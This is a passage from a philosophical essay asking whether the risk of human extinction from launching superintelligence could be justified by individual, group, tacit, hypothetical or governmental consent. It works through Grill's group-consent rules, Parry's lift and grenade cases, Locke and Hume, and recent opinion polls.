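Future people and animals would raise further doubts even if every living person could consent. Anders calls our grandchildren "neighbours in time", but philosophers disagree about whether people who will never exist can have any claim on us. Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have argued that they have no claim to be born, while Beard and Kaczmarek raise objections in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Animals do exist but can't consent, and an AI that killed every human might kill many of them too.

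### Choosing an end and choosing a gamble

Some philosophers' views imply that extinction would not be wrong if everyone chose it. If merely possible people have no claim to exist, only existing people could complain, and none of them would if the choice were unanimous. Such a choice need not be irrational. Finneron-Burns imagines a world in which every human life is wretched, and remarks that it is easier to argue there that extinction would be good.

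Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that a unanimous choice would still wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less morally worthwhile. This explains why letting humanity end might feel like a betrayal, but it is hard to fit into Mill's principle, since it isn't clear that we can *harm* the dead in a way that would justify force against the living. The objection is also weaker against risking extinction than against choosing it, since people who made sacrifices for a better future might have mixed feelings about descendants who took a risk for the same reason.

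The gentlest way for humanity to end would be for everyone to stop having children. Knutsson (2022) remarks that an individual's decision not to have children might be considered obviously permissible, though he doubts that enough people would make it for humanity to die out. This form of extinction also fits Mill best. Nobody has to die early, and anyone who disagrees can have a child with a willing partner, so people can choose separately in a way that the AI gamble doesn't allow. Humanity could also change course for a long time, because a girl born on the last day before births stopped could still have children some four decades later. After 18 years, every survivor would be an adult.

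The AI gamble has none of these features. It could kill children, and adults who had expected to live for decades, and it could do so before anyone had time to reconsider. In its favour, the people who take it don't want anyone to die. Knutsson makes a similar distinction. He sets aside any plan to kill everyone and defends taking part in ordinary decisions in which extinction is one risk among other considerations, such as whether to develop a biotechnology that might greatly reduce illness. He is surely right that people may argue and vote for such a technology. But Mill would insist only on their right to argue for a risk, and would leave imposing it open to control.

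It is also harder to know what people have agreed to when they agree to a gamble. Unlike someone who chooses extinction, someone who says yes to superintelligence wants the cures and the longer life, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to consent to the worst outcome. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that a person can consent to one thing without consenting to what follows from it, and Saunders suggests in a note that for Mill consent may extend only to consequences the person knows about.

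The people who say yes would at least have to know that the launch might kill them, and probably roughly how likely that is. Experts would give them very different estimates, so even if all eight billion people said yes to the same launch, they could be agreeing to very different risks. Someone who accepts a 2% risk because one expert gave that figure has not accepted the 50% risk that Irving fears.

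## Counting consent when people disagree

If a company asked everyone on Earth about a dangerous launch, some people would say yes and others no. A supporter of the launch might hope that enough yeses could count as humanity's consent, but that depends on what effect a single person's yes has.

### What one person can waive

Your dentist normally has a duty not to drill holes in you. Your consent lifts that duty, but not the dentist's duty to the person in the next chair. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (2021) describes consent of this kind as something that "releases people from duties". Each of us can release others only from the duties they owe to us.

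A developer who puts eight billion people at risk of death has a duty to each of them, and each can waive only their own claim. If all but one of them consent, the developer still has a duty to that one person. Unanimity is therefore the default, even though nobody has chosen it as a voting rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry points out that the requirement of informed consent gives a single patient a veto over some treatments, even when many expert physicians disagree. Ten patients on a ward can each have a veto without trouble, because each veto stops only that patient's treatment. If a risk is indivisible, however, one person's veto stops the whole activity for everyone.

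*Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (Liberty Matters, 2015) distinguishes two meanings of unanimity. Under the first, any group whose members agree with one another may go ahead. Under the second, nobody may act until the whole political community has agreed. The difference is usually large, since twenty people who want to start a choir don't need the town's permission. But with a risk of extinction, both meanings require everybody's agreement, because any smaller group would endanger outsiders by going ahead.

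### Why a veto for everyone is hard to defend

Hansson thinks actual consent can't be a general test for everyday risks, because people with vetoes over one another would create "a society of stalemates". He has also objected to borrowing informed consent from medicine for decisions that affect whole groups, such as where to build a factory. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but a company often can't say precisely whom its project will affect. Asking for consent also invites people to accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they ought to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

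A risk of extinction makes it easy to identify the people affected, at least among the living. The objection to finished proposals is more serious. If a ballot offered only an immediate launch or no superintelligence ever, a person with a serious illness might vote for the launch while much preferring a slower and safer project. That vote would be very weak evidence of consent to the risk.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, finds the same difference between the two fields. Patients have usually accepted the aims of medicine before a doctor asks for their consent, but people often dispute what a technology is for. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concludes that technology needs a wider debate than medicine does, but that each individual's judgement should be less decisive.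 One reason is that laypeople are the authority on whether a risk is worth taking but not on how large it is, and in technology the two questions are hard to separate. The same is true of AI. Still, someone who refuses because they overestimate the danger has not waived any of the developer's duties to them.

Defenders of collective informed consent respond to the worry about vetoes by saying that a veto suits some collective decisions, while in others a person's share of the power should depend on how much they have at stake. It would be strange if I could veto the use of a field that means nothing to me when other people needed it to survive. This approach seems sensible for a dispute about phone masts, but it doesn't weaken anyone's claim to a veto over extinction, because if any interest is large enough to justify a veto, it is surely the interest in not being killed.

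A patient dying of a disease that AI might cure also has a life at stake, and might demand a veto over any ban. If the patient could veto the ban and a healthy neighbour could veto the launch, one of the vetoes would have to fail. Rae (1975), a political scientist, argued more generally that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because nobody can avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others. This is a good objection to a theory that requires everyone's consent to every political outcome, but the default here is narrower. A developer needs people's consent to endanger them, whereas a government that imposes a ban owes the patient a justification, and Mill accepts protecting other people's lives as a justification.

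The most practical objection to vetoes is that people can exploit them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask what voting rule a self-interested person would choose in advance. As the rule requires more people to agree, the harm that others can impose on that person falls, reaching zero only at unanimity. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, especially near unanimity, because the project then needs each voter's consent. Someone who wants a launch could still refuse it in the hope that the company would pay for their consent.

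Buchanan and Tullock think a rational person would choose the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs. For street repairs, that rule might require the agreement of only a fairly small fraction of the voters. But they expect people to insist on near unanimity for decisions that could severely harm someone. In their example, changing the permitted use of a plot of land may need the agreement of nearly all the owners nearby. People who want that much protection from a change in how nearby land is used would presumably want at least as much from a project that might kill them.

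### Grill's rules for a divided group

In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), Kalle Grill looks for a standard of group consent short of unanimity. Grill starts by noting that people often want fewer options. Someone who oversleeps puts the alarm clock across the room, and Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. A public policy such as a gambling ban can limit options for a whole group in the same way, but it will often restrict members who never wanted help.

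Grill assumes that we may sometimes treat such a group as if it had consented, even though some members have not. Grill says that strict libertarians reject this assumption because they would not restrict an unwilling person for any benefit. For Grill, group consent is a metaphor for a moral judgement about when the willing may bind the unwilling.

The simplest rule treats a group as consenting if a large enough fraction of its members consent. Grill tests this rule with a case called Altruism, in which some members of a group often choose an unhealthy option and want to keep it. The others rarely choose it, but they consent to a ban because they think it would be good for the people who do. With enough of them, consent to the ban could reach any required fraction. But Grill thinks a million of them would give no better reason than a thousand to say the group had consented, because they are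 restricting other people's lives rather than shaping their own.

A natural repair is to count only members who consent for their own sake, as a fraction of the whole group. In the case called Gambling, a community of 24 considers a local ban on gambling, and the required fraction is 70%. Twenty members are addicts who want the ban for themselves, two rarely gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and refuse. The addicts make up 83% of the group, so the ban passes. Under this rule, a newcomer who supports the ban for the addicts' sake lowers their share as much as one who opposes it. If five more such supporters move in, the share falls to 69% and the ban fails. If four more gambling enthusiasts move in instead, the share is 71% and the ban still passes.

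Grill therefore compares self-interested consent with refusals and leaves the well-wishers out. The addicts' share is then 20 out of 22, or 91%. Adding five well-wishers doesn't change that share, but adding four enthusiasts lowers it to 77%.

People can also refuse for the sake of others. Someone who would benefit from the ban might refuse it because they think the addicts are giving up their freedom too lightly. If we ignore altruists who consent, it seems fair to ignore altruists who refuse, and to count only self-interested consent and refusal. But this also has odd results, since three self-interested members would decide the matter in a group with a million altruistic supporters. Grill suggests that an altruist could count as less than a full person, and that someone with mixed motives could count partly as altruistic and partly as self-interested.

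None of these rules accounts for how much the members gain or lose, and two military cases show why that matters. In Spartan Regime, a decree would stop warriors from lounging in a shady courtyard in the afternoons. The spirit of the decree appeals to 81% of the warriors, though it would hardly affect them. The other 19% can bear their training only because of those afternoons together. In Meanwhile in Athens, a decree would build such a courtyard. It would matter enormously to 81% of the warriors, who are close to despair for lack of conversation. The other 19% dislike the idea but would lose almost nothing.

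If the required fraction is 80%, both groups consent. If the share of supporters in Athens drops to 79%, Sparta consents and Athens doesn't, which seems the wrong way round. Grill offers two ways to account for how much people stand to gain or lose. We could drop the required fraction and ask whether the people who consent for their own sake stand to gain more in total than the people who refuse for their own sake stand to lose. Or we could keep counting people, but give each person more weight the more they stand to gain or lose.

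### A thousand people and a 70% requirement

Suppose 1,000 people must either all take a risk or all avoid it. 550 accept it for their own sake and 200 for the sake of others, while 200 refuse it for their own sake and 50 for the sake of others. The required fraction is 70%.

| What the rule counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All consent, among everybody | 750 of 1,000 | 75%, passes |
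| Self-interested consent, among everybody | 550 of 1,000 | 55%, fails |
| Self-interested consent against self-interested refusal | 550 of 750 | 73%, passes |
| Self-interested consent against all refusals | 550 of 800 | 69%, fails |

Everyone's choice is the same in every row. Counting each altruist as half a person doesn't settle the matter either. If altruists who accept count in favour, the result is 650 out of 875, or 74%, which meets the 70% requirement. If they count against, as another of Grill's rules allows, the result is 63%, which doesn't. So a developer who claimed that humanity had met the requirement would also have to defend a particular way of counting. If eight billion people were divided in the same proportions, two billion would have refused.

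### When a refuser may lose their life

Grill's rules were made for consent to a restriction, where a person who refuses and is overruled loses an option, whereas someone overruled about a risk of extinction may lose their life. Grill treats every imposed cost as a restriction for the sake of argument, so the rules can be extended to cover a launch, but doing so affects nearly every part of them.

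Motives matter much less here, because consent to a risk of death waives a claim, and people can waive their own claims for any reason. Grill discounts altruists because nobody should be able to give up other people's options for those people's own good, but that is no reason to discount someone who waives only their own claim. A man who accepts the gamble for his sick daughter's sake has consented to the risk to himself, though not to the risk to her. A woman who refuses it for her grandchildren's sake has not consented, even if she would happily run the risk herself. So the plain count describes the 1,000 people best, and on that count 750 have waived their claims and 250 haven't. It doesn't settle whether 75%, or any other fraction, is enough to override the rest.

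Grill doesn't fix the fraction, but says that it should be higher the more libertarian we are and that it may vary with the context. A gambler who opposes a local ban can play in the next town or campaign for repeal. Someone killed by a launch has no such options, which is a reason to demand a much higher fraction than for a gambling ban.

Under the cost-weighted rules, the required share of accepters rises with the size of a refuser's loss relative to an accepter's gain. If each refuser loses *c* and each accepter gains *b*, the gains exceed the losses when the share of accepters is more than *c*/(*b* + *c*). That share must exceed 50% when *c* equals *b*, 90% when *c* is nine times *b*, and 99.9% when *c* is 999 times *b*. Enough accepters could outweigh any finite loss to a refuser. Enough good Spartans, each gaining a trivial benefit, could therefore outweigh the comrades whose lives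 they would ruin.

Measuring gains and losses in expected years of life makes things worse for the refusers. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and the launch has a 10% chance of killing everybody immediately and otherwise adds 20 years to each life. Each refuser loses 4 expected years from the chance of death, and each accepter gains 18 from the chance of a longer life. If we count only the accepters' gains and the refusers' losses, 200 accepters outweigh 800 refusers, by 3,600 years to 3,200. A rule meant to protect a minority from a majority would then let a fifth of the people risk the lives of the rest.

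Grill calls these figures gross because they leave out what the refusers would gain and what the accepters would lose. Grill leans towards counting the net effect on each person, but doesn't settle the matter. Someone who wants a ban on gambling to end their Friday-night sprees may also lose a pleasant Sunday poker game, and it seems right to subtract that loss. But each refuser in the launch example would then count in favour of the launch, because each gains 14 expected years. Even if all 1,000 people refused, the group could still count as having consented. Grill recognises that using net costs and benefits leads to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which consent no longer matters directly. Refusal could still matter indirectly, by making the imposition worse for the person who refused, but in this example that harm would have to be equivalent to losing 14 years of life to offset the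 gain.

The result is no better if we require a net benefit to each person separately, which the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls the "individualist" principle. The launch satisfies this principle because each person gains 14 expected years. Although the principle keeps people from being sacrificed for others, it doesn't protect a patient who refuses an operation despite understanding that it would probably be good for them.

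A defender of cost-weighting could argue that years of life are the wrong measure. Grill leaves open whether costs depend on objective values or on what people prefer. If we measured them by preferences, the cost to someone who would refuse the gamble no matter how many extra years it offered would be unlimited, and the rule would turn back into a veto. Any measure between these two requires somebody to decide how much each refuser's life is worth to that refuser. Outsiders are very bad at this, as Mill said and as the study of elderly hospital patients suggests.

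Grill's rules fit a ban on AI better than a launch, because the ban would take away an option. In the 1,000-person example, the group's consent could not justify a ban, since only 250 people reject the risk. But a ban wouldn't need that consent if it protected those 250 from other people. Grill mentions a libertarian position, which he associates with Nozick, that forbids restricting competent people against their will unless this is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. Even that exception might permit a ban. It would be much harder to use in favour of a launch, since a defender would have to show that risking everyone's death was the only way to avoid some other catastrophe.

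Grill ends the paper by suggesting that it may be more sensible to justify public health policy by something other than group consent. If group consent is a doubtful basis for a cigarette tax, it is a much more doubtful basis for risking the lives of people who said no.

### Whether some people can refuse rescue for everyone

Jonathan Parry discusses groups whose members do face death in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*. An attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift to kill the man inside. A passer-by could save him by shooting the attacker, but the man is a committed pacifist and refuses. Parry thinks it would be wrong to shoot. But if five people are in the lift, and four refuse rescue while one wants it, Parry thinks the passer-by may shoot.

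The majority loses because a group does not own its members' lives. On Parry's explanation, each of us can exclude our own good from the reasons others use to justify what they do. When the lone pacifist refuses, his survival no longer counts as a reason for killing the attacker, and no other reason is strong enough. When four out of five people refuse, their survival no longer counts either, but the fifth person's survival is enough by itself to justify the killing.

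Suppose next that the passer-by has only a grenade, which would also kill an innocent bystander. Parry assumes, for illustration, that saving five people would justify killing one bystander but saving four would not. The passer-by may then throw the grenade if all five want rescue, but not if even one refuses. So a single refusal can sometimes block the rescue of everyone, while in other cases a single acceptance is enough to permit it. Whether rescue is permissible depends on the number of people whose survival still counts, compared with the harm to innocent people, and not on their share of the group. This is a good reason to distrust percentages in general, since one per cent of a village of 100 is one person, while one per cent of humanity is 80 million.

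These cases apply fairly well to AI if the government is the rescuer and the launch is the threat. People who welcome the launch are like the pacifists in that they don't want the government to protect them. But the pacifists still object to being murdered, whereas people who welcome the launch have waived their claim against the developer. Parry notes that such a waiver also removes the case for defending the person who gives it. In both cases, the safety of people who refuse protection no longer counts as a reason to intervene, but everyone else's still does, and in the lift case one such person was enough to justify intervening. The developer is not a murderer and may mean well, which would matter a great deal if the government proposed to shoot anyone, but matters much less if it only proposes to stop the launch.

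The bystander is a difficulty for supporters of a ban. Under a ban, patients whom AI would have cured could die, so the number of people the ban protects matters. If only a handful of people objected to the launch, Parry's approach might not justify letting millions of patients die. His approach is less favourable to the objectors here than a strict veto would be.

But the number could never be that small. Parry asks only that people have not validly refused rescue, because otherwise nobody could rescue a person who was asleep. Small children can't validly refuse either, so their survival counts in favour of a ban even if every adult welcomes the launch. The world has more than a billion children under ten, so a 10% risk of extinction would mean more than 100 million expected deaths among them. About that many people die worldwide every two years, so if superintelligence would end all deaths,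 a simple count of deaths would not justify delaying it for very long. But this count is unfair to the children, because the grenade kills a bystander who was in no danger, while a ban leaves patients with diseases they already have.

A developer might turn the comparison around and claim to be the rescuer, with disease as the attacker. In a case of Parry's that helps the developer, Dave will develop a lifelong disability unless a doctor immediately pumps medicine into the ward as a gas. Bob, in the next bed with a slipped disc, can't move and refuses to inhale the gas for religious reasons. Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to release it for Dave's sake. But if Bob were the one who needed the medicine and refused it, Parry thinks releasing the gas would be wrong, even to save his life. So the launch might be justified for the sake of the people who want it, even though others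 refuse.

This version at least avoids the worst feature of the net-cost rule, because the 14 years that a refuser would gain can't count in favour of the launch once the refuser has excluded them. But Bob's case is much milder than the launch, since the gas violates his convictions without threatening to kill him. A closer case would be a gas with a 10% chance of killing everyone in the hospital, and it is hard to believe that Dave's consent would permit the doctor to release it.

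The developer could still appeal to the number of people saved, as Parry does with the grenade. If 10% of humanity refused and the risk was 10%, the launch would cause 80 million expected deaths among the refusers. At Parry's illustrative ratio of five to one, it would have to save 400 million willing people, and a cure for ageing might save billions. But most of those people have decades left, unlike someone in a falling lift, and a slower project might save many of them with less danger to anyone else. Even if the launch saved enough people to be the lesser evil, the refusers would not have consented to it, just as the bystander has not consented to the grenade.

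The developer could still argue that the refusers have a duty to agree, and that a refusal they aren't entitled to make doesn't count. Parry considers this objection for the person in the lift whose refusal means the other four will die. He replies with a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill four people, and a rescuer may divert it onto a bystander only if it threatens five. A man beside the track could become the fifth by stepping onto it. Parry thinks the man has no reason at all to do so, because the claims of the four are already outweighed by the bystander's, and using them again to give him a reason would count them twice.

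Some people will want more argument for that, since four lives seem to be a reason for almost anything. The objection to a duty to accept the AI gamble is simpler. Parry grants that we may have to help strangers when it is easy, such as by pulling people out of a shallow pond, but notes that we don't usually have to if helping would expose us to serious harm. Turning down a 10% chance of death is therefore different from walking past the pond, because accepting it would expose a healthy person to serious harm.

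## Judging substitutes for actual consent

If nobody can obtain consent from all eight billion people, perhaps something else can substitute for it. In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1982) considers centralized decisions, in which one authority settles how much risk a great many people will bear. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency can determine how safe is safe enough, and thinks the most promising justification is the consent of the people affected. Because nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people, he turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to.

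He describes three models of consent, each of which can justify more than the last but is more controversial. A trade-off like this is hard to avoid. A person's signature on a form justifies only what the form describes. If we infer agreement from behaviour, we can include people who signed nothing, but we may misread them. If we ask what a reasonable person would accept, we can include everybody, even people who explicitly refuse, but then nobody needs to have actually agreed.

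The case for a substitute is strongest where somebody has to decide for everyone. A government can't avoid deciding whether to allow a launch, since doing nothing also allows it, but a company can choose not to launch. So if it's impossible to ask everyone, the government has a reason to look for a substitute, while the company may just have a reason not to launch.

### Using AI as a sign of agreement

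Tacit consent is agreement we infer from what people do. In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, MacLean (2006) thinks some sort of tacit consent must justify driving, though he admits he doesn't know how such consent works.

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels freely on its roads tacitly consents to its government. By that generous standard, typing a question into ChatGPT might count as accepting the risks of AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

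Even if every OpenAI user had consented, only about 15% of humanity would have done so. The other 6.8 billion people would face the same risk of extinction, and many of them have never used AI.

It is also doubtful that the users have consented. *Collective Decisions Involving Risk* (Dobell and Parson, 1986) reproduces a US National Research Council committee's list of risks by source. The list distinguishes between risks that people help to create for themselves, such as those from consumer products, and risks that production imposes on others, such as pollution. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine takes a risk of the first kind, because the answer may be wrong. The risk of extinction is much more like pollution, because it affects people who never bought the product.

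Unless a person could have avoided a risk by acting differently, their behaviour doesn't show that they accept it. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses some help with emails and faces practically the same chance of extinction as before. So a person who thinks the gamble is outrageous could sensibly go on using it, just as someone who worries about climate change may still drive to work. The Rutgers researchers also find that people are far less comfortable with AI when it makes decisions about them than when they use it as a tool, so using AI doesn't even show general approval of it.

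Economists face a similar difficulty when they infer how much people value their own lives from the wages they accept for dangerous work or the prices they pay for safety devices. Dobell and Parson report estimates from $200,000 to $2 million per life. They caution that these estimates may not apply more widely, because workers may have too few jobs to choose from and may not perceive the risks clearly.

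Both doubts are greater for AI. A logger can at least look for work in a shop, and knows that trees fall on people. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, 34% of US respondents named AI. The others may have thought of AI and ranked three other events higher. But nobody can consent tacitly to a risk they have never heard of, and these answers give no reason to assume that most users have the risk of extinction in mind when they open an AI app.

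David Hume gave the classic reply to Locke in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country, so his staying doesn't show that he consents. We might as well claim, Hume wrote, that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by remaining on board, although someone carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left.

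Locke thought that people who had consented only tacitly could give up their land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one on unoccupied land. People who reject the AI gamble have nowhere to go to escape it. Hume's passenger can escape the captain's authority by jumping overboard, though he will die, but dying early would not help someone who wants to avoid dying in an extinction.

A defender of tacit consent could instead argue that people who expect extinction but stay silent may have accepted it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues.

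Silence can indicate consent when people know what is about to happen and could stop it by objecting, as when a chairman asks a meeting for objections. Neither condition holds for an AI launch, and the public's silence may have other explanations. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that people with too much to think about disengage from dangers that seem remote, which it calls "existential fatigue". Voters may also care most about the problems they expect a government to solve. A parent who worries more about next month's rent than about AI has not agreed to let anyone risk the family's lives.

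### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give under stated conditions. It can mean either what a particular person would accept if asked or what it would be reasonable for that person to accept. *Obligation and Consent* (2012), a blog post, associates the first approach with Hume because that approach starts from actual individuals rather than an idealised rational chooser.

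Suppose a healthy man would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction, whatever he stood to gain. Bostrom's life-expectancy model might still imply that the gamble was good for him. His hypothetical answer would then be no on the first approach but possibly yes on the second. A developer who starts with the first approach and switches to the second is no longer relying on the answer this man would give.

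We can at least test the first approach. *Obligation and Consent* recommends putting decisions to people like ourselves after they have received balanced information and heard advocates for each side, as in a law court. A few hundred people chosen by lot, with months to question AI researchers, could probably tell us more about what informed people would accept than theorising can.

But good evidence of this kind would also predict refusals. If 70% of a perfectly representative world assembly accepted the gamble, we should expect about 30% of everyone else, or 2.4 billion people, to refuse it on the same information. The only way to get a hypothetical yes from all of them is to move to the second approach and say they would be unreasonable to refuse.

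Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, makes the second approach more precise. Its test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the theory to ask what we owe people who suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from risky activities that greatly benefit society. A pedestrian might reasonably accept a rule that lets people drive if it also provides for the injured. After an extinction there would be nobody to provide for, so the same pedestrian could reasonably reject a rule that permits the launch.

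The standard objection to hypothetical consent is that it doesn't bind anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday.

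Hypothetical consent does sometimes seem to matter a great deal. If an unconscious patient needs an operation at once, a surgeon should consider what the patient would want, and should hesitate if the patient's religion forbids the operation. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by separating two concerns about autonomy. Nonalienation is the concern that what happens in your life should fit your own deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that you should have the final say. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty.

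This is the best reply to Dworkin, and it explains why the operation may go ahead. The patient can't exercise sovereignty while unconscious, so the surgeon does the next best thing and respects the patient's commitments. If the operation could safely wait until the patient woke up, the surgeon would have to wait and ask.

Likewise, in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, a passer-by may stop someone from crossing without asking only when there is no time to warn them. The people exposed to the AI gamble are awake, and the developers have had years to ask them.

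A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without consent because the patient can't answer. This excuse doesn't apply when consent is impossible to get because some people would say no. A developer might argue that the public is like the unconscious patient, since asking everyone is impossible. Asking eight billion people would be slow and expensive, but the main obstacle to getting consent from the adults who object is that they don't agree.

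Another version avoids predictions. In connection with organ donation, Manson discusses "normative consent", an idea from the political philosopher David Estlund. Roughly, if it would be wrong of you to refuse consent, your refusal doesn't count. Estlund's example is a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger can't escape the attendant's authority by refusing.

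The example is persuasive because the passenger gives up little by helping and the wounded need the help badly. A duty to accept the AI gamble would be far more demanding, and Parry's limit on what we owe to strangers weighs against such a duty. Without that duty, refusing isn't wrong, so the refusal still counts.

### Whether governments can agree for everyone

We let governments approve dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, although each may kill people who never agreed to it. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, MacLean (1986) asks how the agencies that set acceptable levels of risk can appeal to the consent of the governed when the governed disagree. He notes that legislatures set up most of these agencies but did not give them unlimited discretion.

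Authority to decide is different from consent. A court has authority to send a burglar to prison without the burglar's consent. Similarly, if a legislature lawfully approved a launch, that would settle who had the right to make the decision, but the citizens who opposed the launch would still not have consented to the risk.

Medicine separates regulatory approval from individual consent. A regulator may approve a drug for sale, but each patient can still refuse to take it. Asveld adds that new medical products usually go through extensive tests in controlled conditions before anyone prescribes them, and then only for narrow uses, while most technologies enter society with much less control. A regulator deciding on a launch would have weaker evidence than it has for a drug, and its approval would also have to substitute for individual consent, because nobody could refuse the risk.

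Elections give the legislature less permission than they may seem to. A government that wins 45% of the vote on a 65% turnout has the votes of 29% of the electorate. Those voters were choosing among parties with policies on many issues, such as tax and schools, and some may have disliked the winner's position on AI. This matters less for ordinary risks, because voters can remove a government that approved a bad dam, but nobody would be left to vote after an extinction.

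A government would also have to decide what chance of extinction is low enough to approve. Dobell and Parson describe an argument about a city that closes its playgrounds after a child dies in a fall from a swing. The writer Hapgood thinks an official may refuse to make every child suffer because of one rare tragedy, but is unfit for public trust if they say the playgrounds are worthwhile as long as fewer than one child a year dies. An economist would reply that either official would reconsider if enough children died.

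The economist is right about playgrounds, and even more so about AI. A government that approved a 1% risk of extinction would be accepting 80 million expected deaths worldwide, whether or not it announced the number. The people who would bear the risk need to know that number to contest it.

Letting private companies choose the figure themselves would be worse than leaving it to an elected legislature. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists were trying to set society's tolerance for risk without democratic deliberation. A legislature has at least some claim to speak for its citizens, can hear objections in public, and doesn't profit from the launch the way a company does.

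Governments can also help people give or refuse consent themselves, which is more useful than consenting for them. In his 2006 essay, MacLean observes that when new technologies or unequal power weaken consent, democratic governments introduce rules to restore the conditions for it or procedures to obtain it. For AI, such rules might require developers to publish their estimates of the danger and give the public time to respond before a launch.

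No single government represents the foreigners who would die, so perhaps states could agree among themselves. An agreement between the United States and China would include most of the leading developers, but more than six billion people live in other countries. The two countries have roughly 1.75 billion people, about 22% of humanity, and the 1.4 billion in China can't vote their national government out.

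Dobell and Parson warn that when society has the power to impose risks on some of its members, those risks may fall on people who are ignorant of them or politically powerless. An extinction risk would threaten everyone, including presidents, but the powerless would have no share in the decision to take it. A farmer in a poor dictatorship would have no vote at home, and the country's government might have no part in an international decision.

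A treaty among all 193 members of the United Nations would be far better, but it still wouldn't be the same as everyone's consent. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same formal say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many of the signing governments would never have faced a free election. International law lets such governments bind their states, but a ruler who took power in a coup has no more right than a developer to waive other people's claims not to be killed.

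A treaty to forbid a launch needs much less authority. Even a dictatorship may protect its people from a foreign danger without asking each of them, just as a passer-by may stop a stranger from shooting someone. So the same 193 governments could have enough authority to stop the gamble without having enough to accept it on everyone's behalf.

### What surveys show about acceptance

This would matter less if nearly everybody wanted to take the risk, but recent surveys give no sign that they do. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold this view, while only 8% say AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten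 human survival.

Opinion varies more elsewhere. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. American adults are only about 3% of the world's population, so even a perfect American poll could not measure what humanity thinks.

How concerned people are about AI doesn't show whether they consent to the risk, though. Someone who is frightened of AI may still want it for the sake of a sick child, just as a nervous flyer may still board the plane. Someone else may be relaxed because they think the chance of extinction is zero, and would refuse if they believed it was 10%.

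Questions that mention benefits come a little closer. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 1,000 Americans responded in May to the statement "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." Of these, 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. But the statement gives no odds, and "risks" could mean lost jobs or poorer schoolwork. Someone who agreed because AI saves time at work has not accepted any particular chance of being killed.

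People also answer questions about society differently from questions about themselves. In a US study by Clearer Thinking, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Consent to a risk of death concerns one's own life, so a question about society may not measure it. The gap may also mean that some people imagine disasters happening to others.

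In policy polls, people choose between options. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that a sample of 1,007 likely US voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered in June. According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the institute recruited them from opt-in web panels. They had therefore volunteered to take surveys, and weighting can only partly correct for that. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, which generally represents the public better. With either kind of panel, a preference for safety standards doesn't show how much danger people would accept once the standards were in place.

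A survey could reveal that only if it described the gamble. The web page *Should we build ASI* does so by asking readers to imagine a global vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence. Building it has a 90% chance of creating a utopia in which people can live as long as they want, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The developers build it only if a majority votes yes.

A yes to this question would be much better evidence of consent than agreement with Verasight's statement, because the voter has read that everyone might die and how likely that is. But the voter is asked to suppose that experts are sure of the odds, and they aren't. The voter also can't choose a slower or safer project, so a yes might only mean that they prefer this gamble to no project at all. And since a majority decides, the question assumes that people who vote no may be overruled.

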